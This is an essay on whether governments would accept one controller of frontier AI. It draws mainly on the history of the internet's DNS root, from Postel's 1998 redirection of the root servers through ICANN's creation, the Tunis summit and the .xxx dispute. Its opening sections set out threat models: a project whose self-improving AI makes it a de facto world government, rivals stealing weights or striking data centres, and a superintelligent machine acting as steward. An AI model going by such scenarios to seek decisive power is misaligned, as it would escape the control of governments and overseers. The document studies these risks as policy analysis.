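# Would governments accept a single steward for advanced AI? Evidence from the history of internet governance

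## What a single AI steward would be, and what acceptance by governments means

A steward has final control over a resource that others depend on, and those others expect the steward to use it for their benefit as well as its own. A single AI steward would be one state, company, international project or AI system with final control over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody holds that position now. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, describes an emerging order shaped by many actors with different kinds of power, divergent incentives and no common plan.

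Some researchers would prefer a single centre for advanced AI, mainly because competing developers may neglect safety as they race each other, while a single developer could slow down or stop. The history of the internet offers some evidence on whether governments would agree to such a centre. The internet depends on one central point, the root of its naming system. The United States held authority over the root for decades, other governments contested this, and in 2016 the United States gave up its role.

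### Why consent matters in practice

A steward with a large enough lead might not need anyone's consent. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project could gain such a lead. The project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The AI then speeds up its own improvement, and the project's advantage over everyone else grows until the project is in effect a world government, unless other actors check it quickly. Governments outside the project may see this coming, and the note lists ways they might respond: stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), skipping safety precautions to catch up, or striking the project's facilities.

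Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists several other measures, short of force, that foreign governments could threaten against an American project. Countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could withhold chips or the machines that make them. Governments could also forbid their citizens to work on the project, close their markets to its products, or pay for a joint rival modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus.

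Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates a stronger version of the sabotage prediction, made by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They argue that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, and would therefore stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralized project prepare responses to military threats, rival projects, theft of model weights and power grabs by insiders.

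These are forecasts by people who expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful. Forethought concedes that many of the threats look unlikely today and would become credible only if governments believed AGI was close. But a government that sees AI as just another technology like electricity may still refuse in milder ways. It may buy from someone else, restrict exports or subsidize a national model, because these are ordinary tools of trade and industrial policy.

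### Four forms of steward

The most general concept of a world with one central authority is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

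Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization. When a single state fails today, its people can emigrate, competitors overtake it, and better-run societies serve as a model for reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. He also warns that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could be damaging and risky.

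A steward is less powerful than a singleton because it controls only one resource, and others may be able to remove it or do without it. A steward would become a singleton if frontier AI grew so powerful that controlling it brought control over everything else, as Forethought's argument predicts. Whether governments would accept a steward is therefore mainly a question about the period before that point, while they can still refuse.

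**A state.** One government could build frontier AI itself or nationalize the companies that do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that the United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8 percent from ownership and influence. Counting all Americans as included assumes that the project stays under democratic control.

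A single steward could be a company. In the single-firm version of Bostrom's proposal, it would be a publicly traded corporation in which foreigners and foreign governments could buy voting shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom accepts that a rival such as China, even as a large shareholder, might still pursue its own project for fear that the United States would restrict exports of the best systems. Forethought doubts that a company could keep final control, since its home government can watch it and take it over. If that is right, foreign governments would judge a company steward largely by its home government.

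The steward could be an **international project**, with several governments sponsoring and overseeing one developer. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It considers this more legitimate than an American project, and less legitimate but more feasible than one under the United Nations.

The steward could be an AI system. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Someone would still have to decide what the machine was for. According to Forethought, that power falls by default to the governing board of the project that builds it. A government that accepted the machine would therefore also have to accept the people who wrote its instructions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people judge AI-backed power by whether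 it is exercised rightfully, even if the system does what its designers intend.

### Development, custody and rules

Control over AI includes development, custody and rule-making, and a proposal can centralize one while dividing another. Development means training new models. Custody means holding the models' weights and the compute, which is the chips and data centres they run on. Rule-making means deciding who may use a model, for what purposes, and which values its developers build into it.

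Under Forethought's plan, one project would do all frontier training through contracted companies, and its members would stop such training elsewhere. Each founding member would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This is threshold control, a rule that a set number of keyholders must act together. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut them down. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

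Bostrom draws the line elsewhere. His corporation would develop and keep the models, while governments wrote the rules for their safety and use.

The separation matters because a government may object to one part and not care about another. For example, a state with no prospect of training a frontier model may care little about who trains it, but a great deal about whether a foreign official can end its access. An American order in June 2026 ended foreign users' access to two AI models.

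### What it means for governments to accept a steward

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two meanings of legitimacy. In the moral (or normative) sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. The sociological sense bears on whether governments would consent, so "legitimacy" here means governments' belief that a body has the right to decide, a belief that leads them to comply without force.

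Compliance alone does not prove legitimacy. A government may follow an institution's rules because it profits from them, because it fears punishment, or because it supports the institution for moral reasons, and these motives look much alike from outside. Buchanan and Keohane note that moral support can last even when interests change or threats lose credibility. They add that a small democracy has little choice about joining the World Trade Organization, since staying out would cost it so much, and that its consent is therefore weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems. The same is true of consent from any government that depends on a foreign-controlled AI model and has no alternative.

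Scharpf (2009), in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that belief in a ruler's legitimacy secures the consent of losers and so greatly reduces the need for monitoring and punishment. Such belief is needed more when a decision demands a severe sacrifice, and less when people may opt out. His example of a "government of governments" is the European Union, which depends entirely on its members' voluntary compliance. An AI steward without overwhelming force would be in much the same position. If it also forbade rival projects, it would be demanding a large sacrifice while removing the chance to opt out.

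People grant legitimacy on three kinds of grounds. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two from Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people". Decisions have input legitimacy when they express the preferences of the people they bind, and output legitimacy when they serve the common interest and solve problems that members could not solve separately. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added process legitimacy, which she calls "throughput". It depends on how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process between input and output is.

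Scharpf's analysis raises a problem for any single steward. Centralization is usually defended by its results, or output, but this defence is plausible only if the constituent governments cannot veto what the centre does. On the input side, centralization has a drawback even within a nation, because one uniform policy cannot fit people who want different things. Overruling a minority also presupposes some common identity, so that the minority can trust the majority to take its welfare into account. The case for one AI steward rests mostly on output, namely safety and an end to racing. A veto would reassure a doubtful government but could also stop the steward from acting quickly, and American and Chinese voters, for example, have no common identity.

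Buchanan and Keohane also propose a moral standard for global institutions. They reject the idea that the consent of all states is enough, because some states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and they refuse to make it a requirement, because that would hand tyrannies a veto. They reject global democracy as a test because there is no global public to exercise it. Their own standard has three parts:

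- Democratic states that respect rights give their ongoing consent.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and acts in line with its own procedures and goals.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to check all this, and can contest the terms on which the institution answers for its conduct, including to whom.

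A secretive AI project would have trouble meeting the third part, because the security that protects its weights also keeps outsiders from inspecting its work. Being accountable to somebody is not enough either. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Under the second part, a single steward can be compared with distributed arrangements, which divide development, custody or rule-making among several holders so that none can act alone on everything. If one of these could deliver significantly greater benefits with a manageable transition, the single steward's claim would weaken.

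An institution could meet Buchanan and Keohane's moral standard without the consent of authoritarian states such as China or Russia. But either country could still build a rival or attempt sabotage, so a forecast of whether a steward would survive has to take both into account.

### How the internet's root works

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Suppose someone in Brazil wants to visit www.example.fr.

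1. The person's device sends the name to a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs.
2. If the resolver has no recent answer in storage, it contacts a root server. The root server holds a copy of the root zone, the short master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr, and returns the addresses of the servers responsible for .fr.
3. The resolver queries one of the .fr servers and receives the addresses of the servers for example.fr.
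4. The resolver queries one of those and receives the numerical address of www.example.fr.
5. The resolver passes the address to the device, which connects to the site directly. It also stores the answers for a while, so most later lookups skip the root.

Whoever edits the root zone could delete the entry for .fr, and every name under it would become unreachable for ordinary users once the stored answers expired. Editing the zone would not let them read anyone's messages.

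The standard argument for having only one root appears in the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), a memo from a committee of senior internet engineers. A name is useful because one person can pass it to another without changing its meaning. With two public roots, customers of different providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. Under the DNS protocol, a resolver accepts the first matching record it finds, so it cannot detect that two authorities disagree. Every domain, including the root, therefore needs a single maintainer.

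The board also considered whether two authorities could share a domain, with one assigning names that have an odd number of characters and the other assigning names that have an even number. This could work only if both agreed to the rule beforehand, and the result would still be a single name space. The technical argument therefore establishes that there must be one list and one agreed set of rules, but not which country, company or committee should keep the list.

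Nothing in the network forces anyone to obey it, either. Each resolver's operator configures the addresses of the root servers, and in the board's words every resolver in effect delegates the root to the servers "of its choice". The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2006), in *RFC 2826*, called the memo very political and observed that the technical specifications describe a tree of names but don't specify whether there may be only one. The overwhelming majority of users use the same tree. A country could point its resolvers at another root tomorrow, and the main deterrent is that the rest of the world would not follow.

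Several organizations coordinate the internet. ICANN, a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates domain names. It also performs the IANA functions, the clerical work of maintaining the root zone, the top-level pool of internet addresses, and the registers of protocol numbers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops and maintains the internet's technical standards. Regional registries distribute blocks of internet addresses to networks in their parts of the world.

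Until 2016 the American government oversaw the IANA functions. RIPE NCC's *What Is Stewardship?*, from the registry for Europe and the Middle East, describes how little daily work this involved. An employee of a Commerce Department agency checked that each change to the root zone followed documented policy. The agency had more power through the contract, because it could dictate the terms and choose who would do the work. According to APNIC's *Internet governance in 2023* (2023), from the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, this role was always going to be a problem for other nations, which had run telephone and postal services under treaties for more than a century.

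A second DNS root could make the same name mean different things in different places, whereas a second AI model does not stop the first from working. This limits the comparison, because governments had a technical reason to stay with one root that they do not have for AI. Their objections to a single steward of the root should therefore count for more as evidence about AI than their continued use of the root. Fear of an AI race might create some of the missing pressure to accept a single steward, if enough governments came to share it.

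The political scientist Milton Mueller is more hopeful. He sees ICANN as evidence that non-state actors can manage critical infrastructure and largely insulate it from geopolitical conflict, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He also warns that states tend to turn technologies into weapons. But his example is a registry, which has far less military value than a frontier model.

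### Five questions for each case

The internet and AI cases differ in scale, in stakes and in who took part. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who held control? The answer may differ for development, custody and rule-making, and the formal holder may not be the one who could actually act.
2. Whose consent was missing? A steward may have the support of companies and engineers and lack that of governments, or have the support of allies and lack that of rivals.
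3. What could the objectors do instead? Exit, meaning departure for a separate system or a credible preparation for it, gives a complaint weight. Objectors without it may comply and go on objecting.
4. What settled the dispute? Persuasion, a bargain, the cost of leaving and plain force can all produce compliance, but only persuasion that the steward has a right to decide produces legitimacy.
5. How far did the outcome bind the strongest party? A promise that the strongest party can withdraw at will gives the others much less than an arrangement in which it cannot act without them.

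## The contest over who would run the internet's root, 1997 and 1998

In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, decided what went into the root zone, and Network Solutions, a company in Virginia, published it. Both worked under agreements with the American government. It was unclear which of them would prevail in a disagreement, or whether the government could overrule both.

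### Postel's list and the market for names

Postel's role began in 1972 when, as a graduate student, he proposed a "numbering czar" for the ARPANET, the military research network from which the internet grew. Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky recount in *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary* that his fellow researchers agreed and he became the central authority in practice. He took the work with him when he moved to the university in 1976, and the Defense Department's research agency paid for it. The name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) appeared only in 1988. In a 1994 policy memo, Postel described the manager of a top-level domain as a trustee for its users and dismissed talk of "rights" and "ownership" as inappropriate.

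The system depended on personal trust. In a 1997 thread titled *eDNS* on a network operators' mailing list, one contributor insisted on taking the root zone "from the IANA" and not from Network Solutions, although the copy came from a Network Solutions machine. The contributor promised to fetch it from somewhere else if IANA said so.

The money in domain names put this arrangement under strain. The National Science Foundation had engaged Network Solutions at the end of 1992 to register names under .com, .net and .org. Registration was free until 1995, when the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for each name, with 30 percent set aside for internet infrastructure. By early 1998 that share had raised more than $46 million, according to NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a proposal from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency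 that became known as the Green Paper. That figure implies total fees of more than $150 million. A root entry for a new domain that could compete with .com was now worth a great deal, and a university researcher with a small government contract would be the one to grant it.

In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 new registries, each with as many as three new top-level domains. Many engineers objected. After months of redrafting failed to produce agreement, IANA and the Internet Society, a membership organization close to the engineers, handed the problem to a committee.

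### The Geneva memorandum

The International Ad Hoc Committee's eleven members came from the two founding organizations, the Internet Architecture Board, a trademark association, a US government networking council and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization. Their plan of February 1997 treated top-level domains as a public resource and would have created seven new ones, including .firm, .store and .web. Twenty-eight new companies, chosen by lottery, would have competed to sell names in all seven. They would have shared one database, run by a Swiss nonprofit, the Council of Registrars (CORE). A small committee would have overseen policy, with advice from a larger body open to every signatory. But Satyendra (1997) pointed out in *Internet Domain Names* that the existing guardians kept significant control, because no policy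 could change without the agreement of the Internet Society and IANA.

The committee put the plan into a voluntary memorandum instead of a treaty. The ITU hosted the signing in Geneva and kept the list of signatories. Its secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, argued that binding agreements had become too slow for the technology. He said groups with a common problem should agree on a solution voluntarily and let the market judge it. Crocker (1997), a committee member, reported in *a view of Geneva meeting* that about 50 organizations came intending to sign and about 80 had signed by 1 May. In September the Commerce Department's Larry Irving told Congress that about 150 had signed.

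The most important governments withheld their support. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States "has concerns" about the committee's authority and would remain neutral for the time being, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advocates Sign Global Accord on Internet Domain Names* (1997). The European Commission thought its member countries had been given too little say. In *US Seeks Alternative Domain Name Plan* (Vesely 1997), an unnamed American official objected to the role given to the ITU, a UN agency. The ITU's support therefore did not satisfy the Europeans, and it counted against the plan in Washington.

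Businesses had their own complaints. Network Solutions called the plan too bureaucratic, and two groups of internet access providers wanted more free-market principles in it. A small Californian firm that claimed the right to assign .web names unsuccessfully asked a Los Angeles judge to block the agreement on the day of the signing. Even in Geneva, many participants thought the committee had moved too fast and consulted too few people. The committee answered that critics should sign and then seek changes from within. Satyendra saw a deeper weakness in the committee's lack of a legal or political mandate.

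On 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system, and the next day the department asked for public comments. Snyder and colleagues interpret that request as the United States asserting its own control rather than accepting the committee's plan. Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on the internet, consulted widely, and in December he met the leading engineers in Washington. In *Jon Postel's papers*, Brian Carpenter (2025), who chaired the Internet Architecture Board at the time, writes that the engineers must have argued for an international approach led by the internet community, but that "of course, he ignored us."

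### 28 January 1998

CORE did not wait for the US government. It signed up almost a hundred registrars and built a working registry, according to John Gilmore, whose account Carpenter reproduces. Gilmore took part in the effort and served with Postel on the Internet Society's board. The only remaining step was for someone to enter the seven domains in the root zone.

Thirteen root servers answered queries from around the world. Network Solutions ran the "A" server, which held the master copy of the root zone, and the other twelve copied changes from it every day. On 28 January Postel emailed the operators outside the American government and asked them to copy the root zone from a machine at IANA instead. *Re: anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* (Simon, 2002) reproduces the email, which Postel sent to Simon a week later. Postel described the change as "a small step" towards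 a time when IANA would edit and publish the root itself.

Users noticed nothing, because the file on Postel's machine was an exact copy of the one at Network Solutions. But the redirected servers would now follow Postel's edits instead of the company's. If he had added .web to his copy, those servers would have published it, while the A server and those still copying from it would not have. The internet would then have had two conflicting roots.

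Accounts differ on how many operators complied with Postel's short email. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the twelve did. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) says he wrote to eight, all of whom did as he asked. Gilmore remembers more than half switching before one operator, possibly the Army, alerted Network Solutions.

Magaziner then telephoned Postel. According to Gilmore, who does not claim to have been on the call, Magaziner threatened that Postel would "never work on the Internet again" unless he reversed the change. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003) reports that a Network Solutions spokesman told the Associated Press the episode had caused uncertainty and raised a concern about who could authorize such changes. Magaziner was gentler in public, telling Tech Monitor that Postel had been within his rights to run a test and adding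 that he did not expect it to happen again. On 3 February Postel told the operators that the test was complete and asked them to go back to the A server.

People who knew Postel still disagree about what he was doing. Postel told the press he was testing whether the root could move smoothly to a new organization. Crocker defended that explanation in 2002, arguing that engineers feared Network Solutions might stop following IANA's instructions and that Postel had to know whether the other servers could manage without it. Gilmore believes Postel was preparing for Network Solutions to refuse to publish CORE's seven domains. Touch (2025), also in *Jon Postel's papers*, remembers Postel wanting to prove that the root was easy to move, so that no organization could claim it merely because it was too hard to move.

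Simon, who interviewed many of the participants, thinks the act was political. The email to the operators does not mention a test or a return to the old arrangement. Magaziner told Simon in a taped interview that Postel suggested the word "test" during their telephone call, to save face. In a second message, Simon added that the operators he had spoken to had heard only of a transitional step. He rejects the word "hijacking" and concludes that Postel was trying to put the root "where he honestly thought it belonged". Crocker replied that Postel could hardly have mentioned his fear of Network Solutions in a press statement, which is fair but does not explain why the email to the operators left out the test. The email is the best evidence of what Postel intended, and it supports Simon. Touch's recollection is compatible with it, since a demonstration that the root could be moved would also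 have shown who had the power to move it.

The operators saw Postel as legitimate, but the officials did not. Simon writes that in the officials' view the engineering community's procedures had "less than nominal legitimacy" to decide how such important resources were used. The government did not need to change the operators' minds because it could put pressure on Postel, whose work it funded, and the operators undid the redirection at his request as readily as they had made it. Leading AI researchers might likewise agree among themselves on who should hold the most capable models, but their agreement would be fragile if a government that funded or regulated them objected.

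### The Green Paper and the White Paper

The Commerce Department issued the Green Paper on 30 January, two days after Postel's email. In it, NTIA argued that as names gained commercial value, people with no formal accountability to the internet community could not keep deciding case by case which domains to add. It proposed a new private nonprofit with a fifteen-member board that would include no government officials. Network Solutions would hand over the A server "when instructed to do so by the U.S. government". Until the new corporation was ready, the government and IANA would add up to five new domains.

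The United States was to end its oversight once the corporation was stable, and no later than 30 September 2000. NTIA presented the date as a compromise between the worry that the United States would hand the system to an untested body too early and the worry that it would "never relinquish" its role.

The Green Paper received more than 650 comments. Postel (1998), in *Jon Postel's response to the Green Paper*, welcomed the nonprofit, praised the Geneva plan and wanted root server functions to move as soon as the new body existed. The Internet Society (1998) wanted the internet community, not the American government, to decide how many new domains there should be, according to a summary circulated with its comments. Some respondents considered an American headquarters an attempt to impose American law on the whole internet. Trademark holders outside the United States objected to a proposal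 that would have sent many disputes over names to American courts.

NTIA published the final policy, or White Paper, in June as *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). It dropped the five new domains and left the decision about adding domains to the future corporation. IANA's informality had hardly mattered for a quarter of a century, but NTIA explained that IANA could not simply carry on because it had no formal organization. It was "a function more than an entity", so it offered no legal foundation to build on.

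NTIA insisted that neither "national governments acting as sovereigns" nor intergovernmental organizations should take part in managing names and addresses. Governments would keep authority over their own country domains and could advise the corporation without a vote. NTIA expected private coordination to be more flexible than government and to keep up with the internet's changing needs. It also said that only a small number of commenters wanted the UN or the ITU in charge. The commenters included some foreign governments, but they were only those who chose to write to an American agency, so the count is weak evidence of what governments in general would have accepted.

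The exclusion of governments did not yet apply to the United States, which would choose the corporation, sign the agreement with it and supervise the transition. NTIA defended the American headquarters by citing the expertise already there and the need for stability, and added that similar objections would arise wherever the corporation was based. An AI project would face the same difficulty, since its data centres and staff have to be in some country. In 1998, though, the United States also held the contracts, and would still have held them if the headquarters had moved.

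### ICANN takes over

Five groups submitted designs for the new corporation. According to Cisco's *Internet Protocol Journal*, Postel, his advisers and the law firm Jones Day drew up the plans for ICANN. Postel sent a draft to the government on 2 October 1998 and died two weeks later, after heart surgery. On 20 October Becky Burr of the Commerce Department wrote to ICANN that its submission was a significant step, but that the public comments raised significant concerns about how the corporation would work. The department nevertheless recognized ICANN on 25 November, with an initial board of nine appointed directors under Esther Dyson. ICANN took over the IANA functions on 24 December.

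Network Solutions at first refused to accept ICANN's oversight, even though the department had recognized ICANN. It agreed only in 1999, as part of a set of contracts with ICANN and the department, and kept the central registry for .com, .net and .org. ITU's *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000) notes that the contracts also allowed ICANN's authority to be terminated, in which case the department could take over policy for those domains.

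Other governments went along, with reservations. The ITU's member states declared in *Resolution 102 (Minneapolis, 1998)* that the allocation of names and addresses should not privilege any country and that managing the internet was "a subject of valid international interest". They also accepted that the private sector was leading the discussions, and asked the ITU only to take an active part. By 2000 about 25 to 30 governments and multilateral organizations were active in ICANN's advisory committee, but few developing countries were among them.

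These governments had reason to expect American oversight to be brief, but the 1999 contracts ran until at least November 2003, well past the promised deadline of 2000. The department also announced that it had "no plans to transfer to any entity its policy authority" over the authoritative root server, a statement the ITU found hard to interpret. American oversight lasted until 2016. Other governments could not hold the United States to the deadline because it had appeared only in an American policy statement with no legal force.

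## Governments challenge American control, 2003 to 2012

The United Nations held the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its broad subject was the gap between rich countries, which were already profiting from the internet, and poor ones, which were not. *Internet Governance* (Huston, 2025) describes how delegates turned to narrower topics, including the Commerce Department's contract with ICANN. Some people called the contract a form of control and others called it a safeguard, but Huston writes that the internet still appeared to be under a single sovereign state in either case.

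### One state above the rest

The Geneva delegates could not settle the matter, so they asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to appoint a group to study it. Its 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society, and served as individuals. In the summer of 2005, the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) put "unilateral control by the United States Government" first on its list of urgent problems. The group explained that, for historical reasons, only one government took part in authorizing changes to the root zone.

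The members objected to the United States holding this authority, but did not accuse it of misusing it. They agreed on the principle that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance.

Many governments had a second complaint, about ICANN itself rather than the United States. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Milton Mueller recalls that officials were shocked to find a California nonprofit making global policy, which they believed only sovereign states had the right to do. Engineers and activists were equally shocked that China, Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted a say in running the root. An American withdrawal would have answered the complaint about inequality among states but left a private body in charge.

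The working group could not agree on a replacement for American oversight, so it offered four models.

| Model | Who would oversee ICANN | Role of governments | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN, which would take over the Commerce Department's functions | Lead | Advise |
| 2 | No special body | Possibly a stronger advisory committee inside ICANN | Equal part in a new discussion forum |
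| 3 | An International Internet Council, for matters of national interest | Lead | Advise |
| 4 | A committee chosen by a new intergovernmental policy council | Lead on public policy and oversight | Companies run a reformed ICANN linked to the UN; civil society observes and advises |

Three of the four models were intergovernmental, with governments in charge of public policy and advisers supporting them. The second was closest to multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share decisions. Most civil society groups favoured it, according to ITU's *PrepCom-3 Highlights* (2005), a daily bulletin from the preparatory talks. But it did not mention the Commerce Department, so a government could read it as either ending American oversight or leaving it in place. The members did agree on a forum where everyone could discuss internet policy, perhaps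 because it would not take power from anyone.

### Washington refuses and Europe moves

The United States responded on 30 June 2005, two weeks after the working group's last meeting. NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) stated that the government would "maintain its historic role" in authorizing changes to the root zone and would continue to oversee ICANN. The United States recognized that other governments had legitimate concerns about their own country domains, such as .fr, and offered to work with them. It supported further dialogue but thought no single venue was suitable for the whole subject.

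The statement gave no date for the end of American oversight, although the policy of 1998 had promised one. NTIA said the United States would keep its role because it would do nothing that might harm the stability of the naming system. But stability requires only a single authoritative list, no matter who approves changes to it.

On the evening of 28 September, at the preparatory talks in Geneva, the European Union broke with the American position. The British delegate, David Hendon, spoke for the Union and proposed a "new cooperation model". The European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005) would have had governments agree on principles for matters including how to share out addresses, add top-level domains to the root and resolve disputes under international law. Governments would have stayed out of daily operations, and existing institutions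 would have remained.

The Register (2005) reported that American delegates answered within minutes that they could not allow any change to their overall control. Ambassador David Gross called the proposal a potentially historic shift towards top-down government control of technical matters. His description was unfair, because the proposal excluded governments from day-to-day work. But the United States controlled the procedure for changing the root zone, so even a modest role for other governments in that procedure would have ended its exclusive authority.

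### The Tunis compromise

On 7 November Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, to ask the Europeans to reconsider. Britain held the Union's presidency at the time. Dawn's *US-EU spat could break up Web* (2005) reported officials' warnings that the quarrel could eventually split the network. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) later suggested that the letter might have prevented any change at the summit.

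Hendon, the chief European negotiator, disagrees. In *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, he writes that the letter had no effect on the negotiators, and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. His account is first-hand, but a negotiator is unlikely to admit giving way under pressure. He does record "a certain amount of diplomatic activity" that autumn, and writes that by November most of his European colleagues preferred to leave the internet to commercial organizations. The letter may have mattered in other capitals. In any case, the Europeans had never agreed on whether they wanted an intergovernmental body.

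When talks resumed near Tunis on 13 November, about 500 delegates remained divided over whether an intergovernmental body should oversee the root. The next day, with ministers soon to arrive, Hendon decided that delegates could agree only on wording that was not identified with any country and that each could interpret in its own way. He came up with "enhanced cooperation", and a colleague drafted half a page around the phrase. The Americans indicated that they might accept it, as did the Brazilians, who were speaking informally for the countries that wanted intergovernmental control. Iran, as Hendon remembers it, was the last to withdraw its objection, late on Tuesday, the night before the summit opened.

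The result was the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). It gave the objectors three things on the main question:

- **Equality in principle.** Governments recognized that they should all have "an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance.
- **Enhanced cooperation.** A process was to begin by March 2006 that would let governments carry out their public policy roles on an equal footing. It would not extend to technical operations without policy consequences.
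- **The Internet Governance Forum.** Governments, companies and civil society would meet to discuss policy. The forum would have no oversight function and could not bind anyone.

The governments also agreed that no country should be involved in decisions about another country's domain. This addressed the fear that a state controlling the root could in theory remove a rival's domain, but the Tunis Agenda included no means of enforcing the principle. The governments acknowledged in the agenda that existing arrangements had worked effectively. ICANN kept its functions, and the Commerce Department kept its contracts and its authority over the root zone.

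Both sides claimed victory. The European Commission announced an agreement on "further internationalisation", according to European Sources Online's *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance* (2005). Huston's judgement that the summit deferred the decision is more accurate. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* points out that the text did not specify where a government could claim its equal footing, or what remedy it would have if others denied it. Hendon had chosen the phrase "enhanced cooperation" for its flexibility, which later allowed the United States to accept equality in principle without giving anything up.

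### The .xxx case

During these negotiations ICANN was considering an application for .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography. The applicant, ICM Registry, argued that a recognizable label would help people find such sites or filter them out. ICANN had passed over an earlier version in 2000. ICM applied again in March 2004 for a "sponsored" domain, one that serves a defined community and follows policies made by an organization representing it.

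The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Declaration of the Independent Review Panel* (2010), which decided ICM's later case against ICANN, recounts the history in detail. Outside evaluators judged ICM's technical and financial plans sound but doubted that pornographers formed a clearly defined community. They fully recommended only two of the ten applications in that round, so ICANN's board gave the other applicants a chance to answer the criticisms. In April 2005 the chairman of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN, reported that no member had expressed specific reservations. On 1 June the board voted six to three, with two abstentions, to negotiate a contract with ICM.

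Governments began to complain in July, when the committee met in Luxembourg. Brazil, France, Denmark and others argued that the domain raised public policy questions. The American representative replied that the process had been open for years, that governments had had several chances to speak, and that it would be very difficult to express views so late.

A month later the United States did so itself. On 11 August Michael Gallagher, the Commerce Department official responsible for the root, wrote to ICANN's chairman, Vint Cerf. He said the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails from people worried about the effect of pornography on families and children, and asked the board to allow more time before acting. The next day the chairman of the governments' committee, writing in a personal capacity, also asked for a delay.

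Internal documents that ICM obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that Commerce Department officials had earlier been content with the application, and that some apparently favoured it. They changed course after conservative Christian groups, including Focus on the Family and the Family Research Council, organized a campaign in which thousands of people sent identical emails. The documents also suggested that the department might keep .xxx out of the root even if ICANN approved it.

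This is the basis for the later claim that the United States threatened a veto. Mueller writes, in a passage quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organization, that the Bush administration "threatened to block entry of the domain into the root". The panel's wording is more cautious. Gallagher's letter did not mention the root, but ICANN's board already knew that his department had the final say over what entered it.

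The board postponed its decision and asked for stricter contract terms. In May 2006 it voted nine to five against a draft contract, and in March 2007 it rejected the application, again by nine to five, with one abstention. Members of the majority doubted that ICM had the support of its community and feared that ICANN would end up policing content. Susan Crawford, who dissented, called the decision unprincipled. She recalled that the United States was supposed to be "a good steward" that stayed in the background and out of questions of content.

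ICM took the case to independent review. Three arbitrators heard evidence for five days in September 2009 and ruled for ICM in February 2010. The Domains' *Report finds against ICANN in denying the XXX extension* (2010) quotes their finding that the board had already accepted the sponsorship criteria in June 2005 and should have gone on to a contract without reopening the question. They also found that the United States and "quite a number of other influential governments" had pressed the board to reconsider. The ruling was advisory, but according to ICANN (2010) the board accepted specific findings in June 2010.

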